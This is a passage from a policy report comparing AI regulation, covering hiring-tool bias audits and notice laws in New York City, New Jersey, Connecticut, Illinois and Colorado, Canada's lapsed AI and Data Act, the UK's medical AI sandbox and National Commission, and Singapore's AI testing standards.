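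New Jersey's agency refused to set a numerical threshold for the first step because people might misread it as a level "below which discrimination is permitted". New York's auditors and vendors have treated a ratio of 0.8 in much this way. New Jersey avoids this misreading, but its employers cannot know in advance which ratio will put them at legal risk.

*New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026) reports that state guidance from March 2026 holds employers responsible for the software they buy from vendors.

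Discrimination law is difficult to rely on because applicants rarely have the evidence to prove a case. New Jersey's agency acknowledges that a case usually depends on statistical disparities, but a rejected applicant knows only her own result. Researchers with access to a vendor's records can get much better evidence. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used one hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended all racial groups at equal rates.

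New York requires employers to publish some statistics but doesn't penalize a bad result, while New Jersey makes employers liable for a bad result but doesn't require them to publish the statistics. The two rules would work better together, because an applicant in New Jersey could use a published impact ratio of 0.6 to start a case. However, employers would then have even more reason to withhold their audits.

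### Notices without audits

Connecticut relies mainly on telling people about the software. From October 2027, employers must disclose the tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from. The trade name lets an applicant find out whether others have had trouble with the same product. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that legislators removed this requirement.

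Unlike New York, Connecticut offers employers a legal benefit, though not a guaranteed one, for testing their tools. If someone brings a discrimination claim, the court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. The provision will probably lead to more testing but little more public information, because employers can keep the results private until there is a claim.

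Illinois also requires employers to notify staff, but its rules on when and how are not final. The draft rules would cover AI that targets job advertisements, which New York's rule leaves out, and would make employers keep records for four years. The state postponed its hearing on the draft in June 2026.

First-time offenders will often get a chance to correct their mistakes. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must generally give violators 60 days to do so, except for knowing or repeated violations, according to 葉. Connecticut's attorney general may allow 60 days for violations up to the end of 2027, LexBlog reports, but the notice duty will have been in force for only three months by then. Neither law lets applicants sue over a missing notice, so enforcement will depend on one public office in each state, as it does in New York.

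### Documented influence and mere resemblance

None of the adopted state measures clearly points to New York's experience in its text, official explanation or drafting records.

Of the later laws, Connecticut's has the best claim to have drawn on New York's. The Washington Legal Foundation paper describes Connecticut's framework as "derived from laws such as New York's LL 144", but cites no hearing or bill analysis to support this. Lawyers at Nelson Mullins wrote the paper, and nearly identical text by them appeared in the National Law Review, so the two publications count as one opinion. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, names Colorado and California as the closest comparisons. The wording of the statutes supports Holland & Knight's view, since the Connecticut and Colorado laws both use the test of whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. Connecticut may well have taken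 the idea of notifying applicants from New York, but Illinois also already required notice.

New Jersey's agency first proposed its rules in June 2024, when evidence about New York City's law was already available. But its explanation for refusing to set a numerical threshold relies on much older discrimination law, and cites state and federal court decisions rather than New York's audits.

The clearest copies of New York's law are bills that have not become law. LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A2726* (2026) describes a proposal to require a yearly bias audit, a summary on the employer's website and ten days' notice to candidates, a combination too specific to be a coincidence. Legislators introduced the bill on 13 January 2026, one day after a similar bill, A3854, expired with the old session, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A3854* (2024). The earlier bill would also have required an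 audit before anyone could sell a tool in the state, which would have covered vendors, whom New York's law does not regulate.

New York State legislators went further in trying to repair the city's law. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Bills Push AI Worker Bias Guardrails Past NYC Law* (2024) reports that worker advocates saw two bills, S7623 and A9315, as filling the city law's gaps. The bills would have required broader and more detailed audits. They would also have let applicants sue both employers and the tools' developers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024). These accounts are good evidence that the city's experience influenced the debate, though they come from supporters and lawyers, not from the bills' official explanations. A9315 passed through two committees and stopped in a third, according to the New York State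 Senate's *Assembly Bill A9315B* (2024).

### Attempts to change the city's law

City Council members have proposed several measures to fix weaknesses in Local Law 144, but the law's requirements have not changed. The most direct was a 2024 bill by Julie Menin, now the council's speaker. It would have set up a working group in the city's human rights commission to review enforcement and write guidance on bias audits, including "passing criteria" for hiring tools. The group could have addressed two of the law's main weaknesses, its lack of a pass mark and its vague data standards. The bill lapsed at the end of the session, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1003* (2024).

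Julie Won's bill of May 2026 would create an AI oversight office, with an online complaint portal, in the department that enforces the law. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), the office's work would concern consumer protection laws, so job applicants might not benefit. The council also ordered a study of automated tools that year, but it changes nothing for employers in the meantime.

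In October 2026, the council considered a much broader bill, Introduction 2602, which would require third-party validation before companies could market, sell or deploy AI systems in the city. This would move the duty to the point of sale, where one check could cover every employer that buys a product. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz objected that the bill does not adequately distinguish between levels of risk, and wanted companies to document their own assessments instead. Validating all AI systems would also require many more qualified auditors than auditing hiring software does.

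### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

In June 2022 the Canadian government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to regulate private companies, which its directive on automated decisions does not cover. The act was part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's main privacy law for business. The act excluded federal institutions, so the directive would have stayed in force alongside it.

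A company would have had to work out whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the company would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor its safeguards, publish a plain-language description of the system and report serious harm to the minister. The minister could have ordered an audit, including one by an independent auditor, on reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken these duties. New York, by contrast, requires an audit every year from every covered employer. Canadian fines could have reached C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was higher.

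The original bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of Parliament could not tell which systems they were voting to regulate. In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed listing seven uses:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring and promotion;
- decisions about whether to provide someone a service, and at what price;
- biometric identification and the analysis of behaviour;
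- moderating and ranking online content;
- healthcare and emergency services;
- decisions by courts and tribunals;
- policing.

The federal questionnaire uses a points system, but under the proposed list, software that ranks job applicants would have been high-impact whatever data it used and however carefully its owner had tested it. The list is closer to the EU AI Act's high-risk fields. It would have prevented companies from lowering their grade with favourable answers, but it would also have treated a crude CV filter and a sophisticated hiring system alike.

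The drafters also had little evidence from the questionnaire to use. When the government introduced the bill, departments had published only about five assessments, and the directive's most informative review led to amendments in April 2023, ten months later. The bill contains no points, levels or reference to the questionnaire. A March 2023 government paper explaining the act lists factors such as the severity and scale of harm. The questionnaire also covers these, but so does almost any risk assessment. Officials may have shared their experience informally. The bill's critics did use the questionnaire's record. The 2024 article in The Conversation that counted 18 published assessments was an argument against the bill.

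The act lapsed while a committee was still studying the bill. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025, and the parliamentary session ended that day at his request. Businesses had called the act vague and burdensome, while civil society groups wanted more consultation and a regulator independent of the minister. These disagreements slowed the bill and made it vulnerable, but Parliament never voted it down.

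The government elected in April 2025 did not reintroduce the act that year, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, signalled a lighter approach to regulation. That left companies with a voluntary 2023 code for generative AI and narrower provincial laws. Quebec requires organisations to tell people when software alone makes a decision about them. Ontario, like Illinois and Connecticut, requires a notice but no audit. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants.

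### Why audits lost ground

The dates give little support to the idea that legislators chose something other than audits because they saw New York's fail. Illinois passed its amendment in 2024, and Colorado passed its first law that May, more than a year before the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The main study of employers' compliance was available by then, but the comptroller's report could have influenced only the laws of 2026. People who thought the city's law was weak also tended to propose stronger audits, as the New York State bills show.

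Even so, New York's difficulties may have made audits harder to defend. Mayuga, then head of the enforcement agency, told the City Council in 2025 that the bias audit was a "novel and, at the time, undefined concept" when the law passed. Legislators elsewhere could reasonably conclude that a notice would be easier to define and enforce.

Industry opposition explains Colorado's retreat much better. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new law to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and groups worried about costs, during which technology companies warned that firms would avoid the state. But the 2024 law required impact assessments, not independent audits, so this opposition cannot explain why Colorado originally left out audits.

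Federal pressure also increased. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects (Jaworski and Bernstein, 2026, *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*). That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name. Colorado's governor signed the replacement only 17 days after the court blocked the original, so the litigation probably hastened the final agreement. The retreat had begun earlier, as legislators had been trying to amend the law since 2024. New Jersey adopted its disparate impact rules despite the federal pressure.

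A preference for existing discrimination law best explains New Jersey, Illinois and California's civil rights regulations. These states already had agencies, courts and precedents for such cases. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights could tell businesses worried about costs that its rules created no new standards. A legislature that requires audits has to define the tools, the calculation and the auditor, and then find someone to check them all. This explanation works less well for Colorado and Connecticut, which created new duties but chose notices over audits.

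Illinois and Connecticut were still willing to involve outside auditors in AI, but not to make every employer that uses hiring software pay for one. Illinois has since passed a separate AI safety law that requires yearly third-party audits, according to 葉. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* reports that Connecticut's law includes a pilot for independent organisations that verify AI systems.

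## What later British and Singaporean rules took from the trials

Companies joined the British and Singaporean trials voluntarily, and by December 2026 very little of what they did there was required of anyone else. The UK government has accepted many recommendations on medical AI but has carried out few of them. Singapore has produced tests, guides and a plan to accredit testing firms, all of them voluntary for companies.

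### The National Commission's report

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body without statutory powers. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026. Like the Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for medical AI, the commission concluded that the current rules suit products that stay the same after approval.

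The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of devices and a way for the public to look up safety problems with a particular product. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it also recommended wider use of sandboxes and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

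The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, less than four weeks after the report. The table compares the Commission's main proposals with those the MHRA had drawn from the Airlock in June.

| Subject | Airlock | Commission | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned updates | Put advance change plans into law and publish guidance on them | Give manufacturers a clear way to get changes authorised in advance | Draft regulations cover some products; draft guidance due in December |
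| When software counts as a device | Update the guidance and add AI examples | Update the definition of a medical device | Consultation due in 2027 |
| Products with few or no duties under device law | Agree who is accountable for safe use | Consider more than self-registration for some Class I products; share responsibility with healthcare providers | Consultation on classification due in 2027 |
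| Monitoring after sale | Publish guidance on reporting and strengthen incident reports | Monitor continuously and report performance more regularly | Subject of the Airlock's third phase |

The two sets of proposals agree closely, and there is some evidence that the people behind them were in contact. MHRA staff shared findings from the Airlock with the Commission during phase 2. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026), an MHRA representative also gave the commissioners a presentation on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer agree certain updates in advance.

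The idea predates the Airlock, since the MHRA had published joint principles on such plans with the American and Canadian regulators in October 2023, six months before the Airlock opened. The Airlock more likely supplied practical detail, such as which kinds of update a plan should cover. The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the MHRA runs the Airlock, set up the Commission and briefed it.

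The Commission went further than the Airlock on other points. None of the Airlock's 31 recommendations proposes fines or staged authorisation. The Airlock mainly asked for clearer guidance on when software counts as a device, while the Commission wants to change the definition. The Commission was also more worried about manufacturers certifying their own Class I products, which it thinks leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients.

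The proposals on classification and on updates affect each other. The draft regulations would not let NHS England use an advance change plan for its summarisation tool, because it intends to certify the tool itself. If the MHRA moved such tools into a higher class, NHS England would have to pay for an outside assessment but could then agree updates in advance. Deciding the two questions separately could leave many LLM tools, which probably change most often, without a formal way to plan those changes.

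### Guidance, law and promises

The MHRA has issued guidance on tools that listen to a consultation and write notes, one of the subjects the Airlock studied. HTN reports that, under the current framework, the MHRA does not regulate some of these tools as medical devices if their makers intend them only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

The guidance partly settles when such a tool starts to influence clinical decisions, a question the Tortus trial left open. The MHRA had given diagnostic coding as an example of such influence, but the guidance treats suggested codes as documentation if a clinician reviews them. It relies on the maker's stated purpose and the clinician's review, and the Airlock's findings cast doubt on both. The MHRA tells users of unregulated tools to consider what information and practices they need for safe deployment,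 which leaves much of that judgement to hospitals and surgeries.

The guidance covers the same subject as the Tortus trial, but that alone does not show that the trial influenced it. Many NHS organisations were already asking whether they could use these tools, so the MHRA had reason to publish advice anyway.

There is even less to report about what the law took from the trials. The draft regulations on change plans came out before the MHRA published its final report on phase 2, so that report could not have prompted them. In it, the MHRA still listed statutory provisions for these plans as something to develop.

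Most of the rest is promises. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) commits the agency to:

- draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026;
- a consultation in 2027 on when AI counts as a device and which class it belongs to;
- a roadmap by spring 2027 with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations.

The draft guidance does not appear to have come out by 5 December. The government also promises only to explore staged authorisation, a much weaker commitment than "accepting" the recommendation suggests.

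Continuous monitoring will need people to read the results. In March 2025 the government said that the MHRA was expanding its capacity to regulate AI "within existing resources", according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). Jennifer Dixon, head of the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale it needs.

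Doctors also want to know who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, welcomed the Commission's view that clinicians should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage. But she was disappointed that the Commission left out some specific recommendations.

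### The AI Growth Lab

The Airlock can show that a rule is unclear, but it cannot test what would happen without it. The AI Growth Lab is meant to do that. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed the lab in October 2025 as an economy-wide sandbox for AI products that current regulation hinders. According to DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the government would make "targeted regulatory modifications", with safeguards and careful monitoring.

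The modifications would be temporary, but ministers could make some permanent through secondary legislation, without a new Act of Parliament, according to the law firm Wiggin. The government would choose sectors that match its priorities. *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, a response by the trade association techUK, lists planning, clinical care and robotics among the government's examples. Either the government would run a single Lab or regulators would run several, according to *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, a note by the law firm RPC.

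The Lab has no legal basis of its own yet. A minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the government intended to introduce legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who supports the Lab, replied that it would need an Act of Parliament. In a written answer of 5 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan still described what the Lab "would" do. The proposal covers areas of regulation reserved to the UK government. DSIT would have to work with the devolved administrations on the rest, which matters for clinical care because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services.

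The best argument for the Lab is that it could produce evidence the earlier British trials could not. The Airlock kept its products apart from patient care, and the FCA's AI Live Testing mostly helps firms comply with existing rules. Suppose a rule required a doctor to approve every discharge summary that software writes. The Lab could suspend the rule in five hospitals for a year, keep it in five similar ones, and count the serious mistakes in each group. Parliament would then know roughly what the rule achieves.

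A planned route into law would also address the main complaint about the Airlock, that its findings had not become policy. But it could make a bad exemption permanent, and companies that used the exemption later would not be supervised as closely as the sandbox participants. A government that created the Lab to promote growth might also be tempted to extend an exemption before its trial ended, as French authorities did with some experiments. Publishing the measures of success before each trial and having an outside body evaluate the results would reduce that risk.

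The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* welcomes the Lab but argues that skills gaps and poorly prepared data hold back AI more than regulation does. If so, companies could get exemptions and still be unable to use AI well. Lord Holmes objected to having Parliament deal one at a time with the growing number of government AI plans that need primary legislation.

Holmes placed the Lab in Britain's "great tradition" of sandboxes, and it clearly borrows their format, but that is different from using their results. The minister said the responses to DSIT's call for evidence would inform the legislation, so that consultation is the best-documented influence on the Lab so far.

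### Singapore's standards and testers

The influence of Singapore's trials has spread mainly through technical documents. In October 2023 IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a mapping between AI Verify's framework and NIST's AI risk management framework. A later mapping covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. Each mapping shows which parts of the two documents correspond, so a company that has recorded how it checks for bias under AI Verify can reuse that record for an American client.

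Singapore also belongs to the international committee that is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 and is developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of standards on testing AI. Its delegates can share what they learned from AI Verify and the 2025 testing pilot. But delegates from many countries negotiate the text, so Singapore's membership does not show that any clause came from AI Verify or the pilot.

The planned accreditation of testing firms is more closely connected to the pilot, which was partly meant to encourage a market for outside testing. An accreditor could check for basic errors, such as the impossible ratios in many New York audits, but could not tell a customer whether an application is good enough, because the deployer still chooses which risks to test.

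The strongest pressure on companies comes from a regulator that already supervises them. A November 2025 consultation paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI and apply controls from development to retirement. It would judge how much each use matters by the possible impact, the complexity of the AI and how heavily the bank relies on it. Unlike a New York employer, a bank could not remove a harmful system from the inventory just by giving its output less weight.

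MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a bank's compliance with them when it assesses how risky the bank is, so few banks would treat them as optional. The proposals draw more on MAS's 2024 review of banks' AI practices than on AI Verify.

| Result | Connection with AI Verify or the pilot | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Mappings to foreign frameworks | Direct | No |
| Starter kit for testing | IMDA names the pilot as a major source | No |
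| Accreditation of testers | Follows from the aim of building a market | Only firms that seek accreditation |
| International testing standards | Possible, through Singapore's delegates | Only where a law or contract requires them |
| MAS guidelines | Weak | Not legally, but MAS supervises the institutions they address |

### Whether a voluntary result is a failure

As the table shows, the results that came most directly from Singapore's trials are not binding. That does not mean the trials failed, because the organisers wanted to record good testing practice and encourage companies to buy outside tests, not to produce binding rules. A binding rule written in 2025 might have committed companies to methods that testers were still working out.

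The pilot produced shared methods. The starter kit gives companies the same risks to test for and the same procedure, but each company sets its own pass mark. Two companies can therefore follow the kit faithfully and reach very different levels of safety.

There is less evidence of a market for testing. The permanent sandbox that followed the pilot tested 13 applications in about ten months, all within a government scheme. Stronger evidence would be companies paying for tests without the government introducing them to testers, and customers refusing to buy untested products.

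The same defence works less well for the Airlock. The UK government had accepted a "legislatively light" approach to medical AI in March 2025, so the lack of a new Act was expected and isn't a failure. But that approach relies on guidance and standards instead of legislation, and the MHRA has yet to publish most of the guidance that the Airlock called for.

The promised guidance on changes will be a good test of the Airlock's influence. A finding from the sandbox will have changed what the MHRA tells every manufacturer if the guidance states who may overrule a failed test and on what grounds, and if the MHRA cites the update that failed NHS England's own test.
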